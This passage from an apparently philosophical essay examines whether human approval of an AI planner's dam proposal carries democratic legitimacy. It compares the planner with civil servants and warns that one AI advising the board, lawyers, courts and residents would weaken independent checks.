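Human approval may not solve this. Susienka expects that people with the power to override an AI will rarely do so, because of psychological and institutional pressure. She also expects the AI's involvement to distance them from the people their decisions affect. By her standard, members who approved the dam without reading about the farms did not bear the moral weight of that decision. They would come much closer to bearing it if they visited the valley, listened to the farmers and told them in person why they had to leave.

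Susienka mainly discusses decisions that doctors and judges make about particular people to whom they have special duties. Her argument therefore applies more directly to seizing a particular farm than to choosing between a dam and a desalination plant. She also goes too far when she says that we learn "nothing about any individual case" from probability, since a surgeon who reports that an operation succeeds nine times out of ten has told the patient something useful.

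The farmers also want more than recognition. Most would probably rather have an indifferent machine let them keep their land than have a board agonize over them and take it. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, insisting only that something is lost even then.

### Ministers and their civil servants

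Ministers have long approved regulations and budgets that civil servants drafted, often on subjects the ministers barely understood. Few people conclude that they aren't bound by such decisions, so critics of AI planners have to explain why a board's approval of an AI's plan should count for less.

A minister's signature never had to make a plan legitimate on its own, because other institutions also contributed. Voters could remove a minister whose dam failed. The opposition had its own advisers, and the finance ministry could question another department's estimates, much as Vice President Biden questioned the military's proposals in the Afghanistan review. Farmers could go to court, where officials might have to give their reasons.

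This is the strongest reply to the critics of AI planners, because it fits all three views of legitimacy. These checks tend to improve results, give the losers a hearing and keep officials under some control. If the reply is right, the board doesn't have to master hydrology, as long as somebody else can catch the planner's mistakes and has a reason to look for them.

The civil service may be a low standard, though, since Richardson objected to unelected human officials settling the aims of policy. Koullas (2009), in *Is Bureaucracy Compatible with Democracy?*, explains Richardson's worry that officials have more power than the average citizen over how to put policy into practice, and that this inequality may be undemocratic. Koullas compares Richardson's reforms with the sociologist Max Weber's analysis of bureaucracy and concludes that the two are incompatible, so governments that adopted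 the reforms would replace their bureaucracies with something else. If Richardson's worry is justified, an AI planner could match the civil service and still fall short of democratic legitimacy. But critics who reject the planner for this reason would also have to object to much of modern government.

### What if one AI system advises everyone?

The traditional checks depend on people who don't all rely on the same source. That may no longer hold if a single AI planner advises the board, the ministry, the opposition, the farmers' lawyers and the local newspaper.

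Rival advice would be weakened most. If three advisers work independently and each has a 20% chance of overlooking leak repair, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three pass on what the same planner tells them, the chance is 20%, and their agreement may make the board more confident. Human advisers were never fully independent, since many trained at the same universities and read the same manuals, so the true figure for them is probably higher than 0.8%.

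The same planner can give different answers to different instructions. The farmers' lawyers could ask it for the best case against the dam, and its answer might well include leak repair. But different instructions won't help if the planner systematically underestimates how much water repairs would save.

Residents could still vote the board out, but they would have less to choose from if every candidate's water policy came from the same planner. They would also find it harder to judge the board's record, because the planner would supply the estimate of what leak repair would have achieved. Residents could notice dry taps or higher bills without an adviser, but the valley may already be flooded by then.

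Courts would keep much of their power over procedure. Judges could still ask whether the board had legal authority, held the required hearings and gave the plan any real consideration, as the legal tests of human involvement demand. Witnesses and records can help answer these questions because they are about what people did. Courts would be much less useful in a case that depended on whether the planner's rainfall forecast was reasonable, if the experts on both sides had relied on that planner.

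Public comments would also continue, and farmers could still tell the board things about the valley that the planner has no data on. But if residents used the planner to write their comments and officials used it to summarize them, the most unusual objections might be left out.

Even if the planner's advice were excellent, Pettit would object to the supplier's power over it. The supplier might be able to change the advice that every party receives, whereas no one can change every civil servant's opinions overnight. Civil servants can also resign, leak a document or tell a new minister about a plan that the last one rejected.

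The region could preserve some of these checks by giving the board's opponents access to the rejected plans, employing a few engineers who can make rough estimates without the planner, and paying for a second planner from another supplier. The second planner would often agree with the first, so residents might think it a waste of money until it included leak repair among the options.
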